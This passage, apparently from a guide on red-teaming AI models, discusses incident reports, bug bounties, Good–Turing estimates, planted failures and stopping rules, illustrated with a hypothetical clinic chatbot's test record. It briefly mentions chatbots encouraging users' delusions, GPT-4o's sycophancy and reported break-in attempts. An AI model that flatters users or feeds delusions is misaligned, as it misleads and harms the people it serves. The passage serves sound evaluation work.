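OpenAI's deployment simulation checks its forecasts against samples of real replies, which can show that a known failure has become more common. Incident reports can reveal failures too rare to appear in those samples, as Epoch AI's report of attempted break-ins did. But someone has to notice the harm and recognise it as a fault, and people whose chatbot encourages a delusion may not do so because they are pleased with it.

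Reports are also hard to turn into rates. As Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out, a bug report doesn't show how many people encountered the bug. If staff merge duplicate reports into a single entry, every type appears once, and the Good–Turing formula gives a useless estimate of 100%. An incident database should keep the duplicates, along with the model version and, if the user agrees, the whole conversation.

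Bounties have the same problem if they pay only the first person to report a failure, since later finders have no reason to come forward. Small payments for duplicate reports would show how easily other people find the same failure. Bounty rules also influence what people look for, as Palisade's did.

When a developer discovers a failure late, it should add a test for that failure and find out why the search missed it. If nobody tried the situation, the next search should cover it and others like it. If testers tried it only a few times, they may need more samples. If the failure is already in the saved transcripts, the judge missed it, and someone should reread other transcripts that the judge passed. Testers had half noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy before the launch, so more prompts would not have helped. A company in that position needs a rule for what to do when experienced testers are uneasy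 but the scores look fine.

Developers can also use late discoveries to estimate the detection rate for natural failures. If a developer knows of ten types of severe failure a year after release, and its testers found six of them before release, the search caught 60% of the known types. The true rate is probably lower, since some types are still unknown. In its next model, the developer can plant failures similar to the four its testers missed, to see whether the new search finds them.

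### A rule for stopping

Before testing starts, a team should decide what would justify stopping, because almost any result looks good enough when a release date is near. It should also report several measures separately. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for the rate of discovery, the range of threats covered, severity, false alarms, reproducibility and novelty, so that a large number of prompts is not mistaken for a thorough search.

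For the clinics' chatbot described earlier, the record of a search might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the team searched | The release version, with 100,000 typed prompts in English and Spanish and conversations of up to 30 messages |
| Who searched | Two separate teams of nurses, pharmacists and security testers, for 20 working days |
| What they found | 38 types of failure, with a 3% chance that the next failure is a new type and an estimated 12 types unfound |
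| Detection rate | 14 of 20 planted failures, but only three of the eight severe ones |
| What they left out | Speech, uploaded files, other languages and conversations that continue for weeks |

The team might have agreed to stop once three conditions held: five days without a new type of severe failure, a Good–Turing estimate below 5%, and at least seven of the eight severe planted failures found. Here the estimate is low enough, but the searchers missed five of the eight. When a team misses that many, five days without a new type is weak evidence that none remain, so it should change its methods and search again with new planted failures. Even searchers who find ten out of ten planted failures could still be missing up to 26% of similar failures, at 95% confidence.

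If the company has to launch before the team meets its conditions for ending the search, the team should record that it stopped because of the deadline. The company can then restrict the riskiest uses, for example by having a pharmacist approve any advice about combining medicines. It should also switch off whatever the team left out, so that patients cannot upload files or speak to the chatbot until someone has searched for failures in those uses.
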